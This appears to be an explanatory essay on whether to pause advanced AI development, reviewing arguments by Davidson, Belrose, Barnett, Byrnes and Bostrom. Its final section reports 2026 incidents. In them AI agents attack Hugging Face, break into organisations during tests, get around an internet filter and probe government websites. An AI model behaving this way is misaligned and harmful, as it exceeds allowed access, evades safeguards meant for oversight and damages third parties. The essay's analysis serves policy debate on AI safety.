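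If an earlier and a later pause are equally long, advanced AI arrives on the same date either way, so society has the same number of years to get better or worse at reasoning. The two pauses differ in how much each would achieve and how likely it is to happen. A later pause that would achieve ten times as much is the better choice unless it is less than a tenth as likely to happen, while one that would achieve only twice as much has to be at least half as likely.

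Worsening reasoning would weaken the case for the later pause, because people would be less likely to agree to it and less able to tell good AI advice from bad. Davidson's preference for the later pause could still be right after a moderate decline in reasoning if his factor of ten is roughly correct, but he offers that figure as a tentative guess. He also supports working now towards a pause, because the world is very far from being able to have one. For the same total delay, he would rather slow development than stop it, so that researchers can fix problems as they appear.

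### The case against pausing

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) opposes a pause for two independent reasons. Belrose thinks countries are unlikely ever to establish a global pause that works as its supporters intend. Belrose also argues that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny.

A pause might also weaken the preparation it is meant to allow. Belrose argues that safety and capability research are almost inseparable, so alignment research may suffer while capability research is on hold. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study, and Belrose thinks their theories from that time have held up poorly. The argument is less convincing against a pause today, because researchers would still have very capable models to experiment on. But it does suggest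 that the yearly gain from preparation would shrink as researchers had less left to learn from those models.

In the discussion of the essay, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30% to 40% if a global pause succeeded, and the risk of existential catastrophe from failed alignment at only 1% to 2%. On those numbers, a pause is clearly a mistake. The tyranny estimate would decide the question against a pause even for someone much more worried about AI. In the break-even example with no change in reasoning, waiting ten years lowers the risk from 20% to 12%. If permanent tyranny counts as equally bad, a chance of it above about 9% would wipe out that gain. If worsening reasoning added 3% a year, that threshold would fall to just under 5%.

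Critics reply that international controls on nuclear and chemical weapons have not produced a world dictatorship, and that monitoring large data centres need be no more oppressive. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) suggests that AI might be different because it keeps getting cheaper to build. The cost of computing has halved every two to three years. Even if a ban on chips raised their price tenfold, continued hardware progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Barnett also cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved about every nine months. If that continued for ten years, a developer would need about one ten-thousandth as much computing power as at the start.

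To enforce a pause for a few years, inspectors might only have to watch a limited number of very large data centres, which resembles ordinary arms control. Enforcing it for decades would require stopping small research groups from sharing ideas, and might lead to policing ordinary computers. That surveillance would directly harm collective reasoning, because people who fear punishment don't report problems or argue with officials. Barnett worries that the resulting distrust would outlast the pause, and notes that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after communist rule ended.

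Barnett put the chance of an open-ended pause, meaning legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, at between 10% and 50%. A temporary measure could become open-ended. Germany suspended some of its nuclear power stations for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Regulation can also have the effect of a ban without being called one. Building nuclear power stations has remained legal in the United States, but Barnett notes that capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

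Other moratoriums ended, some of them too soon. Biologists lifted their 1974 halt on experiments with recombinant DNA once they had agreed on safety rules, and the United States lifted its 2014 halt on funding for some research that makes viruses more dangerous. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Barnett nonetheless counts it among those that became permanent, because a treaty banned tests above ground in 1963.

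A pause on AI may be especially likely to become endless because nobody knows how to prove that a system is safe. Barnett doubts that companies could supply such proof within decades if the law required it. If chips and ideas accumulated during the pause, lifting it could cause a sudden jump in capability, and that risk would make governments even more reluctant to lift it.

### What a pause might speed up

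A pause on large training runs could bring dangerous AI closer if the danger comes from new algorithms rather than larger models. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, which he wrote in 2023 and said in June 2026 that he still basically stood by, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models will never do some of the things that transformative AI would need to do. He thinks another kind of AI will do them, and that it still needs better algorithms, not more computing power. Researchers who can't scale up their models may put more effort into finding those algorithms. Byrnes thinks a pause would probably help, though, if he is wrong and language models are the main route.

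*We're Not Ready* favours a pause if the whole world took part, but is unsure about a partial one. If Byrnes is right that the important progress will come from theoretical work, a pause only on large training runs would also leave a society with less warning, because its inspectors would be counting chips in data centres, which wouldn't reveal that progress.

Byrnes would instead ask researchers to stop publishing ideas that bring transformative AI closer, though he admits this would delay it only a little. It would also weaken collective reasoning, because outside scientists have less chance of spotting a danger or correcting a mistake when companies keep their methods secret. Byrnes partly allows for this, since he accepts that publishing can sometimes help safety enough to justify it.

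In the discussion of his post, he listed ways a pause could affect the next one. It could be "practice for later", since one policy success often leads to others. Or people could remember it as an "overreaction to a big nothing", because nothing terrible had happened while it lasted. A successful precaution often looks unnecessary, and politicians don't want to be known for shutting down a profitable industry for no visible reason.

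One reply was that supporters should say in advance what a pause is for and what would count as success, such as a certain amount of research on how models work inside. People could then judge the pause by something other than the absence of a disaster. But this works only if people can agree on whether the research was any good, and opponents can use AI to write a confident case that it wasn't.

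### Waiting as a patient, not as a species

People who agree about every risk may still disagree about waiting, because they care about different things. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ageing. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Building it immediately would therefore raise their life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone was above 97%, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 more years averages out to 42 years.

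Bostrom asks when to build advanced AI, assuming that safety work lowers the risk over time. In his results, the best delay is usually short unless the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly. A short wait is enough when safety improves very fast, and waiting achieves little when it hardly improves, so the longest delays fall between these extremes.

His models treat people as having a constant chance of dying of about 2.5% a year, which matches an average of 40 years left. But he also says that 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year. The death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, so the constant rate exaggerates the cost of a short wait. With the numbers from the break-even example, this can reverse the answer. Building now gives a person alive today an 80% chance of coming through safely. After a year's wait, the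 chance of surviving both the wait and the arrival of advanced AI would be:

| Share of people who die during the year | Reasoning stays the same | Worsening reasoning adds 3% to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 79.0% | 78.4% |
| 0.76% | 80.4% | 79.8% |

Waiting is better in only one of the four cases, and the differences are small. Someone who wants above all to prevent human extinction would ignore the first column and wait in all four, because waiting reduces the risk from AI itself in each.

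Bostrom suggests moving quickly to the point where advanced AI exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, researchers could study the real system instead of guessing about it. He imagines safety progress being very rapid for weeks or months, fairly rapid for about a year, and slower after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

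One of his reasons for keeping the wait short is that AI just short of this level could destabilise people's "individual or collective epistemic systems". His model counts such harm as a higher death rate while people wait. It doesn't include the possibility that the harm could also make safety research less reliable and lead to worse decisions about when to deploy. A short pause at the end would come when companies had the most money at stake and, if collective reasoning is declining, when people were least able to use the pause well. If AI has improved collective reasoning by then, the same pause could be very productive.

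Critics object most to Bostrom's decision to leave future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He agrees that the analysis is incomplete. According to the paper's online version, he had planned to repeat it from the standpoint of reducing existential risk but set that work aside. He told critics that he doesn't endorse a standpoint that leaves out future generations, all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. Critics also think he should have asked how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence, since longer lives would mean people lose less by waiting. He does model a steep fall in death rates, and finds that the best pauses get longer, though not dramatically unless people care a lot about the distant future.

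He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Military projects might be exempt, work might move to less scrupulous developers, or a temporary measure might become a permanent ban. One critic dismissed many of these as descriptions of failed pauses, not objections to a successful one. That is true, but people deciding whether to pause can't guarantee that the pause will succeed, and their chance of success depends on how well they reason together.

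### The circular problem

A pause is supposed to help a society that isn't ready for advanced AI, but it depends on abilities that may be in decline. The society needs to notice the danger and agree on it before it can start a pause, and it needs good judgement to run one and end it.

Starting a pause depends on evidence that comes largely from the companies whose work would stop. Those companies and their rivals all have an interest in how the public interprets that evidence. If people believe whichever experts their own side prefers, they may respond to a real warning the same way they respond to marketing.

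Verifying a pause requires inspectors who understand what they see and a public that believes them. Inspectors can count chips, but they also have to find out what the chips are being used for. They will probably use AI to help them read the records, as METR's investigators did after the break-in at Hugging Face. In that investigation, the AI assistants often accepted the rogue agents' own explanations. If one country then accuses another of cheating, both governments have to judge whether the evidence is real.

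Ending a pause may be the hardest part, because a society can do it too soon or too late, and worse reasoning can make both mistakes more likely. Suppose a panel reviews an unsafe system every year and has a 5% chance each time of wrongly approving it. Over ten years, the chance of a wrong approval is about 40%. If worse judgement doubles the yearly chance to 10%, the ten-year chance rises to about 65%. The panel can also fail to approve a safe system. If worse judgement halves its yearly chance of recognising one from 30% to 15%, the average wait for approval rises from a little over three years to nearly seven.

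Better tests would help, but Bostrom's model shows that passing a test may be weak evidence of safety. In the model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. If its risk stayed the same, it would pass three tests in a row about half the time. A system with a 10% risk would do so 73% of the time, so three passes would barely distinguish between the two. Bostrom recommends a policy that responds to test results instead of a fixed launch date, and stresses that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

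Building advanced AI safely without a pause also requires people to notice dangers and correct mistakes, and gives them less time to do it. A society too confused to run a pause would probably also fail to develop AI safely without one. The circular problem is therefore mainly a reason to make a pause depend less on good judgement at the time, rather than a reason to press ahead.

One way to do that is for a government to decide now which events would trigger a pause, who would inspect the data centres, and what would have to happen before the pause ended. It could also set an expiry date, so that continuing the pause required a new vote. Settling these rules early limits the damage that later confusion can do. But rules written this year may not fit the AI of 2032, so somebody will need the authority to change them. A safe arrangement would let a small, independent group stop development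 quickly but require wider agreement to restart it or to extend the pause for years.

The problem is also less severe if the people running a pause reason better than the public does. A treaty office with a few hundred good inspectors could do its work in a fairly confused society. It would still need money and political support, and its staff would use many of the same AI tools as everyone else. If there is a tipping point in collective reasoning, a pause that begins after a society has passed it might only delay the catastrophe.

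### What happened in 2026

Companies did pause some of their work this year, which provides a small test of these arguments. According to a comment under Grace's post, Anthropic had said it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other laboratories verifiably did the same, and OpenAI expected coordination, including slower development, to become more important. Both statements left the companies free to continue until somebody worked out how to verify a slowdown.

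The actual pauses followed accidents. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company halted outside tests of hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

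OpenAI soon had to pause again. On 20 September, one of its agents got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. By 25 September, the company had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The incident happened 23 days after the big training run resumed, which suggests that the earlier pause ended before the company's safeguards were good enough. But the second pause was broader, and the company announced it within five days of the incident, whereas it had announced the first about a month after identifying its agents. This somewhat supports Grace's view that pausing gets easier with practice, though the evidence comes from one company, which may have been more alarmed the second time.

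Even the reason for the September pause was unclear from news reports. Press Trust of India attributed it to the agent that escaped the filter, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Both kinds of incident happened, so each report may have given part of the reason. But a treaty partner deciding whether to match such a pause would want to know exactly what had gone wrong.

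On 12 September, between those two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that, according to the news agency ANI. These promises don't cover coordination, which is the hardest part because no company can do it alone. But the evaluators could make coordination easier, because rivals are more likely to slow down together if outsiders can confirm that each of them has done so.

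The White House accord of 29 September covered slightly more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported in *Robust Internal Control*. An auditor's warning would therefore matter only if the company chose to act on it, or if customers and politicians understood it well enough to insist that the company act.

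OpenAI did act on an unwelcome result that month. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model didn't reliably stay within its limits. Bostrom's policy depends on this willingness to respond to tests, and OpenAI showed it at some disadvantage to itself. But OpenAI had also said it would resume the paused training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the decision to end the pause was left to a company that wanted to resume training.
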